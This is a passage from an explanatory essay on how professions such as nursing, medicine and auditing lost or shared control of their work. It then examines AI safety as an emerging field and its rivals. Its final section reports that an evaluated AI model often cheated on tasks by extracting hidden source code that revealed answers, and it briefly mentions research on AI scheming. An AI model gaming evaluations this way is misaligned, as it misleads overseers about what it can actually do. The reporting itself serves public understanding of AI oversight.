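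Researchers at Stanford Law School have followed both programs. By spring 2025 Arizona had licensed well over 100 firms with outside owners, including one owned by the accounting firm KPMG. Utah's program shrank from about 40 participants in 2022 to about a dozen by 2025, after its court tightened the conditions for taking part. Many of the Arizona firms handle injury claims, in which the lawyer takes a share of the money won, so the reform has probably done less for people who need cheap help with a divorce or an eviction.

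Both programs have produced few complaints of harm, which is encouraging, but many clients cannot tell when a lawyer has served them badly. There is little good evidence yet on whether prices have fallen. Other states have mostly not adopted similar programs, and in 2025 California restricted its lawyers from sharing certain fees with Arizona-style firms from out of state.

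## How have rivals, patients and scandals opened professions?

Governments and courts planned the reforms of legal services in England, Arizona and Utah. Other professions have changed under pressure from people who could not rewrite the rules themselves, such as nurses, dying patients and parents whose children had died. These groups gained a share of the work or a say in how professionals did it, often with a legislature's help, though none of them abolished a license.

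### Nurses who practice without a doctor

A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with graduate training who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs. The role began in 1965, when the nurse Loretta Ford and the pediatrician Henry Silver started a training program at the University of Colorado to bring care to children in places with few doctors. The new nurses were subordinate in Abbott's terms, and most states came to require that a doctor supervise them or sign a written agreement with them.

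Only five states let nurse practitioners work independently in 1994, according to Walsh University. *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Becker's Physician Leadership, 2026) lists 27 states, plus Washington, D.C., as of July 2026. Wisconsin's new law took effect on September 1, after that count. The count uses the American Association of Nurse Practitioners' classification. The association's *State Practice Environment* (2026) defines a full practice state as one where these nurses can evaluate, diagnose and prescribe under the sole authority of the state board of nursing.

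Many of the states that allow full practice first require a period of supervision, such as 750 hours in Colorado and 3,600 in New York (Phillips, 2026, *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update*). Phillips surveyed state nursing boards and nursing associations, and respondents from nine states reported serious obstacles to completing these periods, such as a shortage of doctors in rural areas and the high fees doctors charged for supervision. Some doctors therefore earn money from the supervision rule, whether or not it benefits patients.

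In Wisconsin, doctors bargained over the terms on which advanced practice nurses could work independently. Governor Tony Evers vetoed bills in 2022 and 2024 before signing one in 2025. Reynolds (2026), in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians*, explains that the final version required a longer supervised period, limited independent pain treatment and barred nurses from using titles that might make patients think they were physicians. The state medical society stopped opposing the bill after these changes. To practice independently, a nurse now needs 3,840 hours of practice as a registered nurse and another 3,840 in an advanced role with a doctor or dentist available.

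Even then she may need a doctor's name to be paid. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, covers nurse practitioners only when they collaborate with a physician, and lawyers are unsure whether Wisconsin's law satisfies that condition. Employers can also keep requiring an agreement with a physician. Murphy's advice to find out who backs a profession is useful here, because the state has withdrawn its support for the doctors' rule but Medicare and many employers may continue theirs.

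Federal money has also helped the nurses. A $50 billion rural health program scores states partly on how freely nurse practitioners can work (Livanos 2026, *APRN Legislative Updates*). New Jersey won funds by promising full practice authority and could lose them if it doesn't pass the change by the end of 2027. The state had waived its supervision rule during the Covid-19 emergency and kept the waiver for about six years. In 2026 it made independence permanent for some experienced nurses in primary and behavioral care.

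Doctors' allies have proposed laws to increase physician oversight. A Missouri bill would have required a physician to remain actively involved with every patient, which would have undone much existing practice. Livanos, who works for the national council of nursing boards, calls such bills retaliatory. The nurses' success has not settled whether other occupations can practice independently. The AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) reports that Virginia granted physician assistants independence after three years of full-time experience, while Kentucky kept them under supervision.

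### Did patients do as well with nurses?

Randomized trials mostly favor the nurses. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, examined 18 trials in primary care and concluded that patients' health was probably similar or better when nurses replaced doctors, and that patients were more satisfied. Cochrane's later review, *What are the effects of hospital care delivered by a nurse*, covered 82 hospital studies with 28,041 participants and found that replacing doctors with nurses probably made little or no difference to deaths, though the effect on costs was unclear. Many of the nurses in these trials worked under supervision or followed a set plan, so the trials are weaker evidence about nurses working on their own.

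The best evidence on independent nurses comes from emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which gave nurse practitioners full practice authority in December 2016. Nurse practitioners there are assigned healthier patients, so a simple comparison makes them look better than they are. To avoid this bias, Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, compared patients who came to the same department at similar times but with different numbers of nurse practitioners on duty. A patient was more likely to see a nurse practitioner when more were on duty, and the number on duty was unrelated to how sick the patient was.

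Across 1.1 million visits, treatment by a nurse practitioner lengthened stays by 11 percent and raised the cost of emergency care by 7 percent. It also increased preventable hospitalizations over the next 30 days by 20 percent but had no clear effect on deaths. The nurses earned about half as much as the physicians, but the extra care cost more than the lower pay saved. Chan and Chen estimate that giving nurses a quarter of all emergency patients would cost the agency a net $129 million a year.

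The AMA publicized the first and last of these effects in *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. But the same study also supports using nurses selectively. If they took the least complicated quarter of patients, the extra spending would be only about a fifth as large. Individual nurses and physicians also varied so much that a randomly chosen nurse outperformed a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time. A license is therefore a poor guide to how good a particular practitioner is, even when two professions differ on average.

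Emergency medicine is also harder than most of what nurse practitioners do, so the results probably overstate the risk of letting them run a primary care clinic. Livanos cites a study of 27 states that found no rise in disciplinary cases when states waived supervision during the pandemic. That is reassuring, but boards act slowly, discipline few people and depend on patients' complaints.

The laws may have had less effect than either side expected. Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, studied Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota, which had each moved abruptly to full practice. Adjusted for local conditions, primary care visits to nurse practitioners rose by about 1 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. The article's claim that full practice improves access and outcomes goes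 further than its results support.

Nurse practitioners gained independence because they were already doing the work. Patients in many areas could not find a doctor. The nurses also had their own training programs and licensing boards, so a legislature could free them from supervision without creating a new regulator. They could win one state at a time and use each state's record to reassure legislators in the next.

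### Clinics inside stores

Some employers used nurse practitioners to move work away from doctors' offices. In 2000 a company later called MinuteClinic opened small clinics in grocery stores around Minneapolis and St. Paul, and the pharmacy chain CVS bought it in 2006. *Urgent Care Center and Retail Health Clinic Use* (Cohen and Briones, 2026) describes such clinics as handling quick, uncomplicated needs, usually with a staff of nurse practitioners or physician assistants. A patient with a sore throat could see the price on a board and be treated without an appointment.

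The AMA objected that a company owning both the clinic and the pharmacy had an interest in prescribing. It called for investigations in 2007, but the clinics kept opening. Galperin (2020), in *Organizational Powers*, treats retail medicine as a case of a profession losing jurisdiction to a contested innovation. The stores needed only a set of ailments simple enough to treat by protocol, or in Abbott's terms, ailments that call for little inference.

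Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues (2009) compared insurance claims in Minnesota for ear infections, sore throats and urinary infections, and found that treating an episode cost about $110 at a retail clinic and $166 at a doctor's office, with similar quality of care. But the clinics' convenience also attracted people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Scott Ashwood and colleagues (2016) estimated that these additional visits made up 58 percent of retail clinic visits for minor conditions, and that total spending rose by $14 per person a year. Whether the extra spending was wasteful depends on whether those patients needed care.

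The number of retail clinics in the United States then fell from 1,750 in May 2023 to 1,166 in June 2026, according to *Retail Clinics Shrink By 33%* (Ayers, 2026). CVS, Walgreens and Walmart all announced closures. Timothy Hoff, a professor of health policy at Northeastern University, said in an interview published by Medical Xpress (2024) that the retailers had seen an opportunity in the shortage of primary care doctors, but had shareholders to satisfy and would not keep losing money. An employer can quickly take work away from a profession if it controls a place where clients already go and can hire someone else to do it. But it may abandon the work just as quickly, whereas nurse practitioners have built their careers on such work.

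### How California absorbed its osteopaths

Doctors can also absorb a rival. Osteopathy began in the nineteenth century as healing by manipulating bones and muscles, but by the 1950s osteopathic schools also taught drugs and surgery. California's osteopaths had their own college, hospitals and licensing board. The AMA had long called osteopathy a cult, and AMA members were not supposed to work with osteopaths.

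In 1961 the state's medical and osteopathic associations agreed to merge. The osteopathic college in Los Angeles became an ordinary medical school and offered an MD degree to osteopaths who paid $65 and attended a short course. About 2,000 accepted, most of the osteopaths in the state. In November 1962 voters approved a measure that stopped the osteopathic board from licensing anyone new.

The osteopaths who joined got a more respected title and easier access to hospitals, but patients got no new kind of practitioner. The doctors' monopoly was as secure as before, and there was one fewer outside organization that might criticize it. The homeopaths and Eclectics had made a similar choice after the Civil War, when they began to support licensing. A merger like this is possible when the rivals are few, already do much the same work, and gain more from joining the profession than from competing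 with it. It would not suit nurse practitioners, because there are now more than 461,000 of them and giving them all MD degrees would destroy the scarcity that makes the degree valuable.

The merger backfired on the AMA outside California. If an osteopath could become a physician by paying $65, the AMA could hardly argue that osteopaths were not physicians already. By 1973 osteopaths had full rights to practice medicine in every state, and in 1974 the California Supreme Court ordered the state to license qualified osteopaths again. Osteopathy survived because its national association had refused to merge and still had schools in other states. About a quarter of American medical students now attend osteopathic schools.

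### How AIDS patients changed drug trials

Patients have the weakest position of any group that deals with a profession, because they are sick and know less than the doctor. The American AIDS activists of the 1980s are the best-known exception. The sociologist Steven Epstein interviewed activists and researchers for *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), a study of how people without scientific degrees came to be taken seriously on the design of experiments.

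For several years, joining a clinical trial was often the only way to get a promising AIDS drug. Researchers preferred patients who had not been treated before and were taking no other drugs, because this made the drug's effect easier to see. Some participants received a placebo. In the trial that led to the approval of AZT, the first AIDS drug, 19 patients on placebo died, compared with one on AZT. Activists thought it was wrong to ask dying people to accept such a risk for a clearer result.

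The activists made a moral complaint, but they also learned virology, immunology and statistics. The complaint alone would probably have won them little more than sympathy. Members of ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in 1987, studied trial protocols together and wrote glossaries for newcomers. Few had any scientific training. Epstein reports that they found the vocabulary overwhelming at first, then discovered that they could learn it, much like the language of a foreign country. Once they could discuss a protocol in technical terms, researchers found it awkward to dismiss them.

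Researchers also had a practical reason to consult activists, apart from any respect for their arguments. A trial needs volunteers who follow the rules, and activist groups could encourage patients to enroll or warn them off.

The activists' most effective argument was that a rigid trial could produce worse data than one whose rules patients were willing to follow. Participants took their capsules to chemists to find out whether they contained the drug, shared pills with friends who had been given placebo, and took other medicines in secret. The argument was both ethical and scientific, so a researcher could not accept the ethical claim and ignore the scientific one. The activists knew from experience how participants behaved, as the parents in Eyal's study of autism knew their children.

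Scientists already disagreed about whether a trial should include a uniform group of patients or the varied people who would later take the drug. The activists sided with the scientists who wanted varied patients, which gave them allies with credentials. In 1990 a group of prominent biostatisticians endorsed broader entry rules and more flexible designs in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The activists won several changes in how AIDS drugs were tested and approved. In 1989 federal officials agreed to a "parallel track", under which patients who could not join a trial of the drug ddI could still receive it. Trials began to admit a wider range of people and let them take other medicines. From 1990, activists and patients sat on the committees that ran the government's AIDS trials, and on some of those committees they could vote. The Food and Drug Administration began to approve AIDS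 drugs on early evidence, such as a change in blood cell counts, before anyone could show that the drugs helped patients live longer.

Some of the activists later had doubts about that speed. In 1993 a large European trial called Concorde found that healthy people with HIV who started AZT early did not live longer than those who waited. In 1994 several leading activists urged the FDA to demand better evidence before approving a new class of drugs, while others still wanted the drugs at once. Those who asked for better evidence may have absorbed the researchers' outlook, or they may have learned something true about drugs that the other activists had not, and Epstein's account is consistent with both explanations.

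Expertise also divided the movement. Members who had mastered the science spent their time meeting with officials and drug companies, and other members could no longer follow or check what the specialists said there. Most of the leading treatment activists were white, educated men, while women and people of color in the movement often had other priorities, such as access to basic care. Some members of ACT UP proposed pausing meetings with the government. In early 1992 many of the treatment specialists left to form the Treatment Action Group, which people could join only by invitation.

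AIDS activists had advantages that most patient groups lack. They had existing gay organizations to draw on, members with money and professional skills, and the urgency of people who expected to die within a few years. Doctors had no successful treatment to defend, and they needed their critics to take part in their experiments.

### How British doctors lost control of their own discipline

British medicine had governed itself through the General Medical Council (GMC) since 1858. The council kept the register of doctors and could remove people from it, and most of its members were doctors elected by other doctors. Dixon-Woods, Yeung and Bosk (2011), in *Why is UK medicine no longer a self-regulating profession?*, describe a bargain in which the state let doctors regulate themselves and the profession, in return, vouched for every doctor on the register.

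Two scandals discredited that guarantee. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, babies who had heart surgery died at a much higher rate than elsewhere. Stephen Bolsin, an anesthetist, had warned colleagues for years before the operations stopped in 1995. A public inquiry later estimated that between 30 and 35 more infants had died there in four years than would have died at a typical unit. In 1998, the GMC disciplined two surgeons and the hospital's chief executive, who was also a doctor.

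The second scandal concerned Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester who murdered about 250 patients. In 1976 he was convicted of forging prescriptions to feed his addiction to a painkiller, but the GMC let him keep practicing. Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry into his crimes, concluded in 2004 that the GMC had too often put doctors' interests ahead of patients', partly because its members depended on doctors' votes.

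Doctors' majority on the General Medical Council (GMC) shrank in 2003, when the council went from 104 members to 35, of whom 19 were elected doctors and 14 were lay people. Doctors lost their majority in 2009, when the council became a body of 24, half doctors and half lay, all appointed by an outside commission. The reforms also made it easier to prove a case against a doctor by replacing the criminal standard of proof with the civil one. Since 2012 doctors have had to show regularly that they are fit to practice, and a separate tribunal service has heard the cases the GMC brings.

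Dixon-Woods and colleagues think that self-regulation worked well enough for most doctors but had no good way of dealing with "bad apples", the few unable or unwilling to keep their side of the bargain. Doctors trusted their colleagues and were slow to act against them, and the health service's managers did not make up for this. The weakness was as old as the GMC, so it cannot explain why the system fell when it did. By the 1990s, governments favored stronger management of public services, the public was less deferential, and critics of the profession had formed a coalition and could get people to listen. *Everyone is entitled to a good doctor*, a 2007 article, similarly argues that doctors' attitudes had stayed much the same while patients had stopped tolerating poor practice.

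A scandal therefore seems to open a profession only when somebody already has a reform ready and the power to pass it. Bristol was also hard to dismiss because the deaths could be counted and compared with those at other hospitals, an insider had spoken up, and the victims were children whose parents organized.

Some doctors thought reform would do more harm than the problems it was meant to fix. Spiked's *Policing the medical profession* (2001) complained that growing lay representation had already ended self-regulation in effect, and that state control would hurt patients as well as doctors. The claim about self-regulation was premature, because doctors still had a majority on the council. But the worry that a regulator might please an angry public at doctors' expense had some basis. In 2018 the GMC went to court to overturn its own tribunal's decision and have a trainee pediatrician, Hadiza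 Bawa-Garba, struck off after a child's death in an understaffed hospital. The Court of Appeal reinstated the tribunal's lesser penalty. Many doctors said the case would make them less willing to admit mistakes, whereas the Bristol inquiry had wanted them to be more willing.

There is little direct evidence that patients are safer because lay people hold half the seats. The changes came in quick succession, and hospitals began to monitor and publish their results in the same years. That monitoring and publication may have mattered more.

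### The end of self-regulation for American auditors

American auditors lost much more control over their own regulation than British doctors, who kept half the seats on their regulator. Until 2002 a committee of the auditors' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the standards for auditing public companies, and the large firms inspected one another. In January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, Deloitte published a favorable review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

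When the telephone company WorldCom admitted an even larger fraud that June, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers firms that audit public companies, writes their standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, appoints the board's five members. Exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority. Public companies and brokers pay for the board, and the firms it inspects do not control its budget.

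Researchers have found several signs that audits improved. The most convincing evidence comes from foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The board is supposed to inspect these firms, but some governments, including China's, refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

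The reform also reduced the number of audit firms in the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small firms that stopped auditing public companies after the act, and found that the firms that left had been of lower quality than those that stayed. This resembles the closing of the weak medical schools, except that a public body applied the pressure.

However, two decades of inspections by the board have not made poorly supported audits rare. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, and in 2024 the figure was 39 percent. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately choose risky ones, and a poorly supported audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong.

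An independent board also needs people who understand auditing, and most of them come from the firms. Although auditors could not hold a majority on the board, KPMG hired members of its staff between 2015 and 2017 and used confidential lists to learn which KPMG audits the inspectors would examine. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Congress could take over auditing standards from the profession fairly easily because the state already controlled demand for audits by requiring public companies to have them. The SEC had also held legal authority over auditing since the 1930s, though it had mostly let the profession exercise it. And after thousands of employees and investors lost their savings, the audit firms had few defenders.

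Political support has since weakened. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its duties to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept this out of the final law. The SEC removed the board's chair that summer, and by early 2026 it had appointed a new one and cut the board's budget by about 9 percent. Even abolition would not have returned control to the auditors, because the SEC, a public agency, would have set their standards and inspected them.

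## Is AI safety becoming a profession, and who competes with it?

The AI safety field has almost nothing like the registers, written standards and disciplinary procedures that British doctors and American auditors had, and that a government could take over. It is small and young, and several other groups claim parts of its work.

According to one estimate from 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on other safety work, such as policy and advocacy. The figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21 percent a year, and at that rate it would pass 700 in 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 3,000 employees at the time, more than twice as many as the whole field.

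The estimate is rough, because its compiler guessed from organizations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. It probably misses many employees of AI companies who do safety work some of the time. The figures have risen with each revision, partly because the method changed, and one reader calculated that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher. Even if the true number were double the estimate, there would be about 200 American nurse practitioners for every person in AI safety.

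### Getting in

AI safety is mostly open to anyone who wants to practice it, but paid positions are hard to get. The best-known training program, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), matches early-career researchers with mentors. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years and that the program is now almost as selective as Harvard. Applications have grown much faster than the limited supply of mentors and money, so this selectivity does not show that the field is holding down its numbers, as the AMA did during the Depression.

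Reputation matters a lot in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he had to vet strangers. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend, admits people who have won "significant trust" from existing members. They usually earn it by posting good work on LessWrong, a larger forum that anyone can join. Working on AI alignment for a living is not enough. Weber listed election by existing members among his methods of closure. But this route is unusually open in one way, since a talented person can take it without a degree, which has not been possible in medicine for a century.

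The field's members often know one another outside work. Many live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and Transformer describes researchers who share friends, homes and romantic partners with people at the companies they study. Professional ties can also be close. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has a founder and several researchers who came from AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, the best-known donor in the field. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field, and most people seem to handle them in good faith.

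One study of the culture of AI safety describes a typical way into the field. A student joins a campus group, reads books and online forums about the risks of AI, and takes a job at an AI company while still following the same forums. By the time these recruits work in companies, universities and government, they already share an outlook. This is closer to the social and cultural closure that Harrits looked for among Danish students than to a legal monopoly.

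A shared outlook can also affect research. Transformer cites a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The paper takes the danger seriously, but warns that much of the evidence came from a small, overlapping group who expected very powerful AI soon and might read too much into a model's behavior. It compares this with the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach language to apes some 50 years ago.

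Funding has been concentrated too. When the article appeared, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the article criticizes the circle that funds its publisher.

The field looks more open if we count new organizations and new sources of money. In a 2026 count of 323 documented events in the field's history, such as foundings and grants, 24 organizations started in 2024, more than in any other year. None of them needed permission from an existing body. Government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and investors put about $268 million into safety startups. Of about $764 million in itemized grants, Britain's AI Security Institute accounted for $159 million and another British agency, ARIA, for $74 million.

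But the count covers recent years in much more detail than earlier ones, so some of the apparent growth comes from better records. It also includes only seven new organizations in 2025. And new money does not always bring in new people, because governments spending it on AI safety may have to hire from the same small group.

### What the field lacks

AI safety has no standard degree or qualifying examination. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counts the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI among the field's new professional bodies, though the association also covers AI ethics, as its name suggests. Nobody can expel a member of the field for bad work, and licensing is still only a proposal. By Parsons's criteria, AI safety is not yet a full profession, because no institution tests practitioners' training or makes sure they use it responsibly.

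Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and had to collect many of the papers for their study from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they do not publish in the usual places. According to Transformer, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they were too busy or did not know how to write a machine learning paper. Peer review lets strangers judge the work, although in computer science it is slow and often poor.

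In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University tries to supply one missing element, a code. The paper starts from a difference between safety research and other AI research. Most AI research shows what a system can do and judges it by its average performance, while safety research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by someone who is trying, and so must judge it by the worst case. If a system passes 99.9 percent of tests, the safety researcher needs to look at the other 0.1 percent.

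Navaie's code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. It also has a three-level scoring guide and a procedure for deciding disputes about dangerous information. Its four levels of disclosure let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details and still let someone check their work.

Navaie scored ten published papers to see how far current practice falls short. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations properly, a better record than in many fields. He scored them alone, and with only ten papers, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28 percent. In a separate test of the scoring guide on eight papers, scorers agreed well, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

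Navaie's code applies to research claims, whoever makes them, unlike the codes that older professions adopted. The AMA's, for example, told doctors whom they could work with. Navaie wants the evidence to be open to audit without anyone certifying that a system is safe. An outsider with good evidence could therefore meet the standard, but in practice it could still exclude small groups, which may not be able to afford independent verification. The code is voluntary. Navaie recognizes that whoever adopts it first will be at a disadvantage, and looks to research venues, funders and laboratories to apply it.

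### Safety and ethics

Judging the dangers of advanced AI is a vacancy in Abbott's sense, and AI ethics is the safety field's closest rival to fill it. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, while safety researchers have concentrated on catastrophes that more capable systems might cause.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers disagree about priorities. Critics of AI safety say it draws money and attention away from people already being hurt and toward disasters that may never happen. Critics of AI ethics say its demands for justice are often too general for an engineer to act on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe both arguments and think each side needs the other.

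The dispute is partly about who gets to define "safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that a field's boundaries affect whom governments and the public treat as experts. They propose that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal.

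A wider definition of AI safety would give ethics researchers a stronger claim to be heard when officials discuss the subject, which is what Harding and Kirk-Giannini want. But it could also let established safety organizations claim bias and privacy as part of their field, much as psychiatrists claimed ordinary unhappiness as part of theirs.

Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in that set. About 83 percent of collaborations were within one community.

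Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. A path runs through shared coauthors, so if Ann has written with Bob and Bob has written with Carol, Bob links Ann to Carol. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have very many coauthors, as in most sciences, and only a little comes from the divide between safety and ethics.

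Another test in the study is better evidence of a divide. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but not huge. About half of the researchers with two or more papers had also used terms from both fields. The study left out preprints and forum posts, where much safety research first appears, and people can read each other's work without writing a paper together.

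Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of 3,550 papers and found that both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They distinguish four ways the fields deal with each other. Researchers can attack the other side, ignore it, share conferences with it while keeping to their own topics, or work with it on common problems, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend. The third looks like the settlement that Abbott called a division of labor, with one side handling fairness and the other alignment. Both sides may then neglect the problems they share.

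The two fields also differ over evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers about studies with human participants, such as interviews and experiments. Those from technical backgrounds tended to value such studies less and to collaborate less with other disciplines. Many respondents had attended the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, so they were probably more willing than most to work with other fields. If technical researchers win cognitive exclusiveness and decide what counts as evidence that an AI system is safe, people who study its users will find it harder to be heard.

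### Do machine learning researchers count as experts?

Machine learning researchers have a strong claim to judge AI systems, because they invented the methods these systems use. According to Krueger, most of them for years considered it fringe to worry about extinction. Some safety researchers reply that experts in building AI know little about its dangers.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with a survey. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. He asked how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves. In his detailed results, 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (In his summary, he writes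 that 21 percent had heard of it, which is inconsistent with that figure.) Another term was "scalable oversight", supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and 58 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The people who knew the terms least were also the least worried.

Field concludes that the safety field should explain its basic concepts better. But he took the terms from reviews of safety research, so the test favors people who have read that research. A homeopath could have used the same method to show that regular physicians knew little about homeopathy. Knowing a theory's terms doesn't show that the theory is true, and people who are already worried about AI have more reason to learn them. Specialized terms are hard in any field, and more than 40 percent of the respondents also knew little or nothing about two standard machine learning terms.

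About 77 percent of the survey's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent thought that people generally overstate those risks. So many respondents took the subject seriously without knowing its vocabulary. Officials who treat that vocabulary as a sign of competence may overlook these people, a barrier that AIDS activists also faced.

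Machine learning researchers make the opposite complaint about safety researchers. It concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations to learn how it produces its answers. The subject became very popular among people entering the safety field. According to Transformer, researchers in language processing say these newcomers keep rediscovering old methods because they pay too little attention to academic work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed it on the views of the AI company Anthropic and its associated donors. Such public disagreement among the field's leaders makes it harder for them to present a united claim to a legislature.

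### Lawyers, governments and laboratories

New regulations create work for lawyers. In *The AI Legal Specialist*, Nicola Fabiano (2026), who has a law practice in Italy, argues that the European Union's AI Act and similar laws require a new kind of professional. He says that data protection officers, privacy lawyers and compliance officers have each taken on some of the work, but none of them covers all of it. The specialist he proposes would have advanced legal training and enough technical knowledge to talk to engineers directly.

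Fabiano claims "juridical primacy" for this specialist, arguing that only legal methods can settle with authority what a regulation requires. He says this does not place the specialist above other professions. In Abbott's terms, however, it is a claim to the inference, because a jurist would judge whether the system behavior an engineer reports is lawful.

The claim is reasonable for questions of law. It becomes doubtful when a law uses a word such as "safe" or "adequate", because an engineer's judgment may then decide the legal question. Fabiano's proposal also has features of a professional project. He wants an international standard for the new specialist, and he has registered a detailed list of the required skills, with a certified date, but has not published it. So far this is one lawyer's proposal and does not show that the legal profession as a whole is trying to take over AI governance.

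In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Abbott would probably see this change of language as a possible case of reduction. If officials come to think of dangerous AI mainly as a security problem, like espionage or hacking, security agencies become the natural choice to handle it. But a new name can simply reflect a new government's preferences, and these two do not prove that different people now do the work.

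The AI companies are the strongest rivals. They own the most advanced models, and many researchers think they have to join a company to do relevant work. Companies also influence what their researchers say. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look. He said people avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Another former researcher said claims about the benefits of AI faced a much lower bar than claims about its drawbacks.

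AI safety researchers seem to compete mainly with corporations, as the American lawyers in Abbott's study did, but unlike those lawyers, many of the researchers also work for the corporations they compete with.

### What evaluators could see and publish in 2026

Outside evaluators are the part of the field that most resembles an established profession, because they examine other people's work and report on it. Their job also requires considerable judgment. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length of software task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not trust either number and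 relied partly on other scores that OpenAI had given it.

METR did this work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. Both sides understood informally that the review would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

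Evaluators have asked for much more access than this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late, because some of the worst failures could happen while a company is training the model or using it internally. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Any evaluator would benefit from such a rule, but the argument does not depend on that, because an incident during training is over by the time an outsider receives the finished model.

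In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators this kind of access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR could not do a supervisor's job, because Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also thought that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shared a building with some of those companies' employees.

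Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on October 15 and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not veto what they published but could require them to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic was also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so the new work is already attracting firms from outside the safety field.

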